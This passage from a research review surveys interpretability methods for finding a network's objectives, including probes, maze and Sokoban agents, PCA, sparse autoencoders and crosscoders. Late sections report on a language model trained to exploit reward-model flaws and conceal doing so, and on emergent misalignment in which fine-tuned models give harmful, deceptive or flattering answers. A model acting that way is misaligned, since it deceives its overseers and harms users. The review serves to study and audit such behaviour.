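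A probe can predict a label accurately even if the network did not compute it. The label may be easy to work out from the network's input, so researchers train the same kind of probe on the raw input and compare the scores. The probe may also be flexible enough to learn the task by itself.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a test for the second problem. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

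| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real task. But the large probe could have scored almost as well on nonsense, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Barez and colleagues write that when selectivity is low, it is unclear whether the probe used the intended structure or spurious features.

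The random-tag control also has a flaw. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.5 per cent on random tags, which made it look unselective, although another test in the same work suggested the opposite. The paper traces the conflict to the false assumption that activations cannot carry information about random labels. If the activations identify a word, a probe can recover the random tag attached to it.

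A better control tests for a specific shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a state taken from a language model's written reasoning will work when researchers copy it into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it. Someone probing for objectives could similarly shuffle labels among networks with the same amount of training.

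### Information that the agent does not use

Even a selective probe may find information that has little effect on behaviour. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three language models navigate 5-by-5 grids, showing them only the neighbouring squares. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the remaining distance to the goal for each possible move, calculated on the part of the map seen so far.

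With the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probe identified the best move in about 98 per cent of states, but the model chose it in about 41 per cent. Across the three models, the probe was right and the model wrong in 34 to 58 per cent of states. The reverse happened in less than 2 per cent.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the models represent the value of each move without reliably acting on it. Alternatively, the activations may contain the map, and the probe may do the last part of calculating that value. The probes worked in states that required a detour, where straight-line distance gives the wrong answer, but that does not fully rule out this explanation.

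Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. A direction can be good for reading a signal but poor for steering with it. Suppose one activation is x = s + n and another is y = n, where s is the signal and n is noise. The best readout is x − y, which recovers s exactly, so the probe's direction is (1, −1). But when the signal changes, only x changes, so the activations move in the direction (1, 0). Pushing along the probe's direction also changes y, which the signal doesn't affect.

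Luo and colleagues therefore learned a second set of directions from how the activations change when the values of the moves change, for example when a square goes from free to blocked. Steering along these directions worked more consistently, especially in later layers. In a simulated web shop, combining the value probe with this steering raised the average reward of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 0.358 to 0.452.

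In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four robot policies that take written instructions by changing the instruction to name a different object in the same scene. In simulation, the policies still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials, and for the newly named one in at most 13 per cent. Yet linear probes recovered the newly named object with high accuracy in the two policies that the team probed most closely.

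The likely reason is that robot datasets often pair each scene with one object, so a policy can learn what to pick up from the scene alone. This resembles a maze in which the cheese is always in the corner. Treating the probe's output as the robot's goal would have been wrong in most trials, so researchers need interventions as well as probes.

### Cheese channels in a maze network

In an early attempt to intervene on goals, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a convolutional network with 3.5 million weights that already showed goal misgeneralization. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right of the maze. When they placed the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top right corner.

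In about 5,000 mazes where the network had to choose, a simple statistical model using three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted the choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after controlling for the number of steps, which suggests that the network is more likely to go to the cheese when it appears closer in the image.

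Mini and colleagues inspected the network's activations by eye instead of training a probe. The activations about halfway through the network form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map of the maze, and they found 11 channels that were active at the position of the cheese. They then replaced these channels' activations with ones recorded in other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's preferred move at the decision point changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place.

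In a further test, they set a single activation in one channel to a large positive value. Changing this one activation, out of 32,768 at that layer, was often enough to send the network to the corresponding part of the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. Edits that targeted places far from the usual route to the corner often failed, just as the network often failed to go to real cheese placed there.

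These experiments are good evidence that the network uses the channels to locate the cheese, but weaker evidence about its objective. A mouse that wants cheese but is wrong about where the cheese is would behave like the edited network.

Mini and colleagues also computed the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, and they found that this was often equivalent to hiding the cheese from the network. Adding the difference did not make the network more likely to go for the cheese, although one might expect it to if the difference measured the strength of a desire.

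### Plans in a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), the most complete probing study of an agent, examines the plans of an agent trained to play Sokoban. In this game, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent was trained on 8-by-8 levels with four boxes and four targets, and it has no built-in model of the game. Its network has three recurrent layers, which update their internal state three times before each move, and each layer has 32 activations for every square of the board.

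Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would plan using two quantities, defined separately for each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

Each quantity can be up, down, left, right or never. The labels come from what the agent does in the rest of the episode. The smallest probes used only the 32 activations at the square in question, so they had 160 weights.

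Most squares have the label "never", so Bush and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of a label's true cases that the probe finds with the share of its predictions of that label that are correct. The scores for the three layers, averaged over the five labels, were as follows.

| Input to the probe | Agent's direction | Box's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
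| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Activations, 3 × 3 squares | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Raw board, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The raw board is an easy baseline to beat, because a patch of it does not show where the other boxes are. Even so, a probe with 160 weights could hardly compute the agent's route by itself, so the network must have done most of that computation.

The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive updates, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of an episode, its decoded plans became more accurate during the wait.

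To test whether the agent follows these plans, they built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for one box. Without intervention, the agent uses the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level using the long route.

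| Layer | Agent's path, probe's weights | Agent's path, random weights | Box's route, probe's weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In this agent, unlike in Luo and colleagues' language models, the same directions work for both reading and steering. Without intervention, the agent failed all of another 200 levels, in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor. Adding the direction that represents a better move at a single square let it solve such levels without extra computing time.

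This is strong evidence for variables that govern what the agent will do next, but they are not goal variables. After a successful intervention, the agent took a different route but still pushed every box onto a target, so its apparent objective had not changed. The decoded plans give some hints about the objective, because they connected boxes to targets even in levels with extra boxes and in levels from which Bush and colleagues had removed the agent. But this is an interpretation of the plans, and no probe was trained to detect the objective itself.

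### Following a variable through training

Bush and colleagues also examined how the plans developed during training. The agent trained for 250 million transitions (steps of play), and they saved a checkpoint after every million for the first 50 million. The probes' scores rose mostly near the start, and at 50 million transitions they were still somewhat below those for the finished agent.

At each checkpoint, they also counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent could solve only if it first stood still for five steps. This number correlated strongly with the probes' scores. The correlation fits the idea that the agent uses the decoded plans, but it is weaker evidence than the interventions, because many abilities improve early in training and would correlate with one another anyway.

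Bush and colleagues had to train new probes on new data at every checkpoint, because the labels depend on what the agent does. For the same board, a square might be labeled "left" at one checkpoint and "never" at a later one, after the agent has found a better route.

Training a fresh probe for each version of the agent makes it hard to follow one variable through training. The formula for magnetisation is the same at every temperature, so a change in its value means that the magnet has changed. In the Sokoban study, only the method for making the labels stays the same. The resulting curve measures how well a fresh probe predicts the current agent's future behaviour, not the value of a variable inside the agent. It could rise because the network represents its plans more clearly, or because the agent's behaviour becomes more regular. If an early agent moves almost at random, even a perfect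 probe would score badly.

Labels that do not depend on behaviour, such as the position of the cheese, would solve part of the problem, because researchers could give every checkpoint the same inputs and labels. Features would still drift between checkpoints. Researchers could try to correct for this by fitting a map between two checkpoints' activations on the same inputs, then using it to apply the old probe to the new checkpoint. But a flexible map could also hide a real change in the objective, which is what the researchers were looking for.

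*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* draws on an analogy with psychological models of associative learning to propose that a few latent variables describe an agent's goals and evolve predictably during training. If so, a probe for one of these variables would need a definition that holds at every checkpoint, which a series of separately trained probes does not provide.

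### Maps and plans in a language model

Arghal and colleagues probed GPT-OSS-20B in the same grid worlds they used to test its behaviour. The model receives the whole grid as text, writes some reasoning, and then chooses a move. The probes used activations from just before and just after the reasoning. Each probe received activations and a square's coordinates, and predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing, or lay outside the grid.

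A probe with a hidden layer labelled about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It reached 75.7 per cent on 11-by-11 grids, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The probe found most of the true agent and goal squares but also gave the same labels to neighbouring squares. Even on the largest grids, its best guess for each position was less than two steps off on average.

Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the map non-linearly. But the linear probe's design may explain much of the gap between the two probes. It adds separate contributions from the activations and the coordinates, so a change in the activations shifts the scores by the same amount at every square. It can therefore hardly represent a goal that moves around the grid. The non-linear probe has 1,024 hidden units, about as many as the unselective probes in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, so interpreting its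 accuracy also requires a control.

The decoded maps helped to interpret the model's mistakes, as on average 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues suggest that many failures come from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by luck. The model's moves also agreed with the true grid more often than with the decoded one (about 87 per cent against 83), so the decoded map is at best a rough copy of whatever the model acts on. Agreement improved when Arghal and colleagues allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

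During the reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded maps fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while the next move became easier to predict. A separate decoder, which predicted the next ten moves all at once, got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the reasoning and 66.5 per cent after it. For plans of five or more moves, the best decoder using activations from before the reasoning did better than the one using activations from after it. It predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases.

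Random guessing is too easy a standard to beat, even though it would get five moves right only 0.1 per cent of the time. Routes through a grid often continue in a straight line, so a decoder that had learned this pattern would do better than random guessing without any access to the model's plan.

Arghal and colleagues also intervened on the model by copying in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Changing a single layer at the positions they had probed did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers together, and only at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the answer. The probes could decode roughly where the goal was and a short stretch of the plan, but the study did not show that the model uses either in the form the probes found.

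In 17 per cent of runs with no door, the model picked up the key even though it was useless. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. The map probes had no label for a key or for an attraction to one, so they could have worked perfectly without detecting that attraction.

### Subgoals in sequence models

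The probes in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* come closer to finding objectives. The researchers trained sequence models to predict the moves of other agents, which had to visit coloured squares in a set order. In the grid version, each subgoal was one of four pairs of colours. The training data contained the agents' observations and moves but no rewards, tasks or subgoals.

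Linear probes could still decode the current subgoal. Their accuracy jumped from about 30 per cent in the early layers to about 50 per cent around the middle of the network, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four equally likely subgoals. Perfect accuracy may be impossible here, because an agent's first few moves can be consistent with several subgoals. As the agent's moves revealed more about where it was heading, the probes assigned a higher probability to the correct subgoal.

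The researchers then used the subgoal labels to train a small linear controller for each subgoal, which modifies the activations at one layer while the model chooses its own moves. Switching on the controllers in the right order let the model complete new combinations of subgoals, in sequences longer than any in its training data. The controllers worked best in the middle of the network, although the subgoals remained readable almost to the last layer.

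Of the results here, these come closest to a variable for what an agent is trying to achieve. However, the model was trained to predict another agent, so the probes detect its estimate of what that agent is pursuing. The researchers also trained the controllers to produce each behaviour, so the controllers' success shows that small linear changes can direct the model to a subgoal, but not that the model normally uses the quantity the probe found. Finally, the subgoals change several times within an episode while the weights stay fixed, so they do not show how training forms an objective.

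### Why an objective is harder to probe for

Training a probe requires examples with different labels. A single trained network provides many of these for the cheese's position, which changes from maze to maze, and for the next move, which changes from step to step. But the network's objective may be the same in every maze, and then all the examples would have the same label and couldn't be used to train a probe for the objective.

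Researchers could get variation in the objective by comparing separately trained networks, but these arrange their units differently. They could compare checkpoints from one run, but training changes other things along with the objective. The third option is to study a single network whose objective depends on the situation, and the maze network may be one.

The mazes have no loops, so the routes to the cheese and to the corner are the same up to a decision point. The first move is therefore the same whichever destination the network ends up choosing. Researchers could label each maze with the network's eventual destination and train a probe to predict it from the activations at the start. They would have to match the mazes for distance, since distance alone predicts the destination fairly well. Then they could push the activations along the probe's direction. If the network went to the corner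 while the cheese channels still marked the cheese's true position, the intervention would probably have changed the network's goal rather than its representation of where the cheese is.

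## Searching network activations and training histories without labels

A probe can find only a quantity that someone has already labelled. When nobody knows which objectives a network might have, researchers need methods that search its outputs, weights or activations without labels. Like the unsupervised methods physicists use on spins, each of these methods assumes that the quantities that matter have some property, such as varying a lot or changing abruptly.

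### PCA across checkpoints

An early example is *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which applied PCA to language models' losses on individual tokens throughout training. The models' paths changed direction during the same short window in which they became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The one-layer model did not improve in this way, and its path did not change direction.

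Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, applied PCA to a family of 24 small transformers they had trained to predict y from x. Each training sequence contained 16 pairs of x and y, where y was a weighted sum of the eight entries of x, plus noise. The weights in this sum stayed the same throughout a sequence and came from a list of M possible sets. A network can predict y by memorising the list or by using ridge regression, a general method that works for any set of weights. M ranged from 1 to 32,768, except in one case where it was unlimited.

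1. They recorded every network's predictions on the same 512 sequences at each checkpoint, which turned a checkpoint into a list of 8,192 numbers.
2. They stacked the lists from all checkpoints of all 24 networks into one table and ran PCA on it.
3. They plotted each network's path through training on the leading components.

The first component followed the loss on these sequences, so it mostly measured how far training had progressed. The second was related to the difference between memorising and using the general method. Networks with M between 16 and 128 moved towards the general method, then turned away and ended up memorising. For M = 128, the turn came around step 14,700 of 150,000.

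Carroll and colleagues left the two ideal solutions out of the PCA, and it still recovered the difference between them. But they knew both solutions in advance and identified the second component by projecting the solutions onto it. The two components also accounted for only 27.5 per cent of the variance together.

Using outputs avoids the problem that each network orders its hidden units differently, because a prediction for a given input means the same thing in every network. It also makes the method behavioural, with the limits described earlier.

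A turn in a PCA plot can also appear when nothing has happened. If s runs from 0 to 1 over a long random walk, the first component follows cos(πs) and the second follows cos(2πs), up to scale. Since cos(2θ) = 2cos²(θ) − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola that turns halfway through the walk. Carroll and colleagues therefore trust the turns in their plots only because the loss on unfamiliar tasks turned at the same steps. Their curves also looked fairly different when they used only evenly spaced checkpoints.

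A dominant principal component is not strong evidence of structure either. The first component of a random walk is expected to account for about 61 per cent of its variance, as Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*.

### The most prominent feature

Suppose a network's activations depend on the topic of a text and on the objective the network is pursuing. The topic contributes +3 or −3 along one direction, and the objective independently contributes +1 or −1 along a perpendicular one. Their variances are 9 and 1, so the first principal component is the topic direction, which explains 90 per cent of the variance and carries no information about the objective.

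Other unsupervised methods also pick out the topic rather than the objective. An autoencoder with one latent variable has an average squared error of 1 if it keeps the topic and 9 if it keeps the objective, so training leads it to keep the topic. An algorithm that sorts the activations into two compact clusters divides them by topic for the same reason.

The objective is the second component here only because nothing else varies. If 50 features of writing style also varied, each with a variance of 2, the objective would rank 52nd and account for less than 1 per cent of the variance.

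In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that this problem affects searches for a model's knowledge. They examined contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe on pairs of statements that answer the same question "yes" and "no". The probe gives the two statements probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true, and training minimises

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident. A probe that tracks truth can satisfy both conditions, but so can a probe that tracks any other yes-or-no property of the question. For example, a probe that outputs (1, 0) for questions that mention a banana and (0, 1) for all others would have zero loss.

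Farquhar and colleagues also tested this by adding one of two irrelevant words to film reviews at random. Unsupervised methods often found a real feature of the activations, but it was which word was present instead of whether the review was positive.

*Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (Xu, 2026) reports something similar in training histories. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter language model on simple stories and mixed a second task, recalling a value paired with a codeword, into about a tenth of the sequences. In one run, the model's recall accuracy over unfamiliar distances swung between 40 and 78 per cent for much of training, while its loss on the stories fell steadily.

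Xu applied a version of PCA to the weights' displacement from their starting point. The leading direction accounted for about 80 per cent of the squared displacement, and Xu attributes it to steady drift from language training. The switching between the two tasks took place mostly in the remaining directions, so the leading direction alone would not have revealed it.

The size of the remaining displacement was not a reliable substitute. In the same run, its correlation with recall accuracy was +0.85 over the first 4,000 steps and −0.73 after step 6,000. A usable order parameter would need to keep the same meaning throughout training. These were two training tasks, and Xu did not test whether the network had anything like a goal.

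### Dividing a run into stages

Other methods look for stages instead of directions of high variance. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence of measurements as coming from a small number of hidden states. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, used one to compare training runs:

1. Train the same kind of network 40 times with different random seeds.
2. Summarise the weights at each checkpoint with 14 statistics, such as their average size and variance.
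3. Assume that every checkpoint is in one of K states, each with its own typical statistics, and that fixed probabilities govern the moves between states. Fit the statistics and probabilities to the runs.
4. Choose K using a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra states.

For networks that learned addition modulo 113, the model mapped several routes from the same starting state to the same final state. Of three example runs, the one that generalised fastest went directly to the final state, and the slowest passed through two other states first. Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs skip it and time spent in it is associated with slower learning. The routes differed mainly in how far the overall size of the weights fell after the network had memorised its training data. It fell by 1.7 standard deviations on the fast route and by 0.6 or 2.1 on the slower ones.

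The map needs no labels, but someone has to choose the statistics. Measures of the weights' size and spread could be almost identical in a network that seeks red things and one that seeks round things. A hidden Markov model can also divide a gradual change into stages. For example, if a statistic rises evenly from 0 to 1, a three-state model will fit it better than a one-state model by cutting the run into low, middle and high stretches.

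*Latent States in Neural Networks* (Guan, 2026) included a useful control for this. Instead of following one run, Guan trained ten separate classifiers on each successive period of data, using Reddit posts divided into 35 periods and Yelp reviews divided into 56. Guan then matched the hidden units across networks, reduced the networks' weights with PCA, and fitted a hidden Markov model to the sequence.

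The classifiers worked better on data from other periods in the same state than on data from different states, even when the periods were equally far apart in time. However, this advantage was only modestly larger than the one Guan got by cutting the timeline into blocks of equal size. The states matched changes in the mix of labels more closely than they matched distances between the weights. Some of the advantage remained after Guan controlled for the labels, so the states contained other information. But a search for changes of objective could easily find changes in the training data instead.

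Hoogland and colleagues placed the boundaries between stages at plateaus in the LLC, the complexity measure discussed earlier. Once researchers have fixed the checkpoint spacing, smoothing, time axis and tolerance, a program can find these boundaries without further judgement. In a small language model, it found five stages. Hoogland and colleagues used separate measurements, chosen by hand, to work out what the model was learning in each stage. For example, it first learned which token tends to follow which, and later learned to continue sequences that had appeared earlier in the text.

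*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) introduces POLCA, a method for finding changes during training that don't show up in the overall loss. POLCA splits the change in each example's loss into contributions from movement in different directions in weight space, then groups examples whose contributions follow similar curves. If movement in one direction lowers an example's loss by 0.5 while movement in another raises it by 0.5, the two changes cancel and the example's total loss stays the same.

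In a language model, several groups corresponded to grammatical constructions, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Two groups of similar-looking noun phrases moved in opposite directions. Grouping the ordinary loss curves showed sudden improvements only very early in training, while the decomposed curves showed them at various later points.

This might suit a search for goals, since a switch from seeking the corner to seeking cheese should affect episodes differently depending on where the cheese is. But the data would have to include episodes that distinguish the two objectives, and someone would have to identify what separates the groups.

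### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, describes how researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as a combination of features, of which only a few are active at once:

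f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here f lists the strengths of the features, each column of D is one feature's direction, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus, in the simplest version, a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the strengths. This autoencoder usually has far more latent variables than inputs, unlike the ones physicists use on spins.

With so many features, a sparse autoencoder can represent both the topic and the objective in the earlier example. But it may return thousands of features, and someone must decide which of them, if any, concerns an objective. It can also miss an objective that never varies, because if the objective adds the same vector to every activation, the constant c can absorb it.

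Following features through training requires matching them between checkpoints. Barez and colleagues describe SAE-Track, which initializes each checkpoint's autoencoder with the weights of the previous one, so that a feature keeps the same index. Studies of this kind, including work from 2026, find that features for individual tokens form first and more abstract ones later. The features' directions keep drifting even after their meanings have settled.

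A crosscoder instead learns one list of features for several checkpoints. The checkpoints share f, but each has its own D, so the length of a feature's column in D shows how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint. Plotting this length against the training step gives a curve much like the curve of magnetisation against temperature. Barez and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that applied crosscoders to checkpoints from pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text.

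These curves can show a feature appearing when it was already there. Suppose a feature contributes 0.4 to the activations at an early checkpoint and 2 at a later one. If the crosscoder reconstructs a contribution s as u, the loss is (s − u)² for the error plus λu for the penalty. This loss is lowest at u = s − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, the crosscoder records nothing at the earlier checkpoint and 1.5 at the later one. Barez and colleagues report that crosscoders with this kind of penalty do produce false "new" features, and that an improved version reduces the problem but may not eliminate it.

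Rotation causes a similar error. If a feature's direction turns by 60 degrees between checkpoints, a detector fixed to the old direction will register only half the feature's strength, because cos 60° = 0.5, even though the network may be using the feature as much as before. According to Barez and colleagues, current methods of this type cannot distinguish a feature that fine-tuning introduced from one that the network already had but now represents differently.

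### Susceptibilities

Elliott and colleagues' follow-up study of the mouse and the cheese used susceptibilities to find influential starting states. The term comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility is the rate at which magnetisation changes with an external field. It can be calculated without applying a field, because it equals N/T times the variance of the magnetisation at zero field.

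The same reasoning works for a network. Start with many slightly perturbed copies of its weights, as in estimates of the LLC, where copies with low loss L are more probable. Now move a small fraction h of the training data from general text to computer code. The loss becomes L + hΔ, where Δ is the loss on code minus the loss on general text. For any quantity φ that depends on the weights, the average over the copies changes at the rate

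d⟨φ⟩/dh = −nβ Cov(φ, Δ)

where nβ again sets how strongly the loss restrains the copies, and Cov is the covariance across them. Researchers can therefore estimate the response without retraining the network.

Garrett Baker and colleagues introduced this approach for language models in 2025. They chose φ to measure one component at a time and made a table of many components' responses to many kinds of text. In a transformer with about 3 million parameters, the main patterns in the table separated the attention heads that continue repeated sequences from those that predict common combinations of tokens.

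Susceptibilities have an advantage over PCA on activations because they measure a response instead of a variance. A goal variable that barely affects the activations might still respond strongly when episodes that distinguish two objectives become more common. But estimating susceptibilities requires a lot of computation. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have so far demonstrated a closely related method, which estimates the LLC of individual components, only on toy models.

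### Planted objectives

Researchers can test a search method by training a model to pursue a chosen objective and checking whether the method finds it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's outputs during training, and to avoid revealing that it did so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations with the model. The fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

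This result shows that an audit can uncover a hidden objective, but people chose what to examine and combined the clues. Later work has automated more of the process. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, cite auditing agents that uncovered a language model's planted goal on their own. Their own study tested an agent on 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes:

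1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the same 10,000 passages of text, which have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Subtract one model's activations from the other's at the middle layer, and average the differences for each of the first five tokens.
2. Insert the average difference into a prompt that makes the model output related words.
3. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 ordinary questions.
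4. Give the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which proposes what the fine-tuning was for and can test its ideas by sending prompts to both models.

The second step produced words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Another language model, given the true answer, graded the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
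|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without activation differences | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent given the differences was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning, even though it could send only a tenth as many prompts. However, "objective" here means what the researchers trained the model on. In 20 of the 33 models, that was a set of false facts, for example about baking cakes, and naming the topic was enough for a grade of 2. Six others were trained to play a word-guessing game, and six were trained on bad advice. The model with a preference for cats is probably the only one with a planted preference in the usual sense, and the agent identified that preference without sending any prompts.

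The results also depended on the fine-tuning data being narrow. Minder and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted to something that every training example had in common. To test this, they took the component of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the difference and replaced it with the same component from the original model. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data in all three models they tried and improved predictions of general text in two of them.

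Mixing one unrelated passage into the fine-tuning data for every ten examples weakened the trace substantially, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The mixing also made one of the three models learn the false facts less well, but the loss was much smaller in the other two. A model can therefore learn most of what its trainers intended and leave little trace of it in these differences.

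### Two models or one training run

Comparing two models works well because it removes much of what they share. In the earlier example, the topic contributes +3 or −3 to both models' activations on the same text, so subtraction cancels it. If fine-tuning changes the objective from −1 to +1, every difference is 2 along the objective's direction and zero along the topic's. The objective then accounts for the whole difference between the models, although it accounted for only 10 per cent of the variance within one. The same subtraction recovers a constant vector that a sparse autoencoder might have absorbed into c.

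Within a single training run, nobody knows which checkpoints to compare, and a run with 100 checkpoints has 4,950 possible pairs. If the two checkpoints are far apart, the difference between them also includes many other things the network learned in between. The change between nearby checkpoints may be too small to see, since a shift of 2 spread evenly over 50 intervals is only 0.04 per interval.

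Fine-tuning also starts from a network that already has features. Early in an ordinary training run, the features are still forming, so the difference between two checkpoints may not correspond to any feature in either one.

Minder and colleagues tried a harder comparison, between a base model and its chat-tuned version, which they had further fine-tuned on false facts. The agent did about as well as before, so the narrow fine-tuning was detectable even alongside the much larger change from chat tuning. But when they looked for traces of chat tuning itself, they found few or none. An objective that forms during ordinary training would be part of a broad change like chat tuning, so these results give little reason to expect the same method to find it.

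Comparing two models may not always require looking inside them. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 method in which a language model reads many pairs of responses that the two models gave to the same prompts, then summarises how the models differ. On many measures, it did as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and it found more abstract differences in behaviour. However, it can only describe differences that the prompts bring out.

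### Whether the labels can be trusted

A search returns a direction, a group of examples or a stage of training, which a person or a language model then names. The name can fit the examples but misdescribe the network. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for "confessing previous faults" that appears in a fine-tuned model but not in the original. Its appearance does not show that the fine-tuned model uses the feature, or that the original lacks a representation that could produce the same behaviour.

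Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders can learn different features from different random starting weights. Before naming a feature after an objective, researchers should at least repeat the search with new starting weights and check that the feature appears again.

The most convincing labels here come from cases where researchers already knew the answer. Carroll and colleagues had formulas for both solutions, and Minder and colleagues had a description of each model's training. Even then, the agent's labels captured the topic much better than the details. For example, "investment advice" may be an accurate label for a feature without showing whether the model recommends risky investments, merely discusses them or warns against them.

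When the answer is unknown, researchers can test a label by using it to make predictions. If a feature supposedly represents seeking cheese, its value should predict where the mouse goes in new mazes where the cheese is far from the corner. Changing the feature should change the mouse's destination without changing its ability to find a route. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs comes from looking back over finished runs, so these tests would be most informative if researchers recorded their predictions before training continued.

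## A test on language models whose conduct shifts during fine-tuning

Researchers can run such tests on emergent misalignment, a broad change in conduct that a few thousand narrow training examples can produce. The change is easy to repeat because it needs so few examples, and researchers know when training on the bad examples began. They have proposed three internal variables that might track the change: a persona feature, a shared direction in the activations, and a sudden turn in the trained weights. A useful variable should change before the behaviour does and recur across random seeds and datasets, and altering it should alter the behaviour.

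### How researchers produce and measure it

In the original experiments, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from fine-tuning on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice in the same fields did not have this effect.

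The usual measure is a misalignment rate. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Many studies use only eight questions. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) argues that unclear concepts, fragile datasets and too few causal interventions can lead researchers to overinterpret such results.

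The rate also doesn't show which behaviours changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user. The usual rate correlated well with the average size of the change (0.84) but left about 40 per cent of the variation in the eight behaviours unexplained. When two fine-tuned models had identical rates, the largest difference between them on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase. Sampling noise alone would give about 0.07. A variable that predicts the rate could therefore still miss much of what changed.

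### A persona feature

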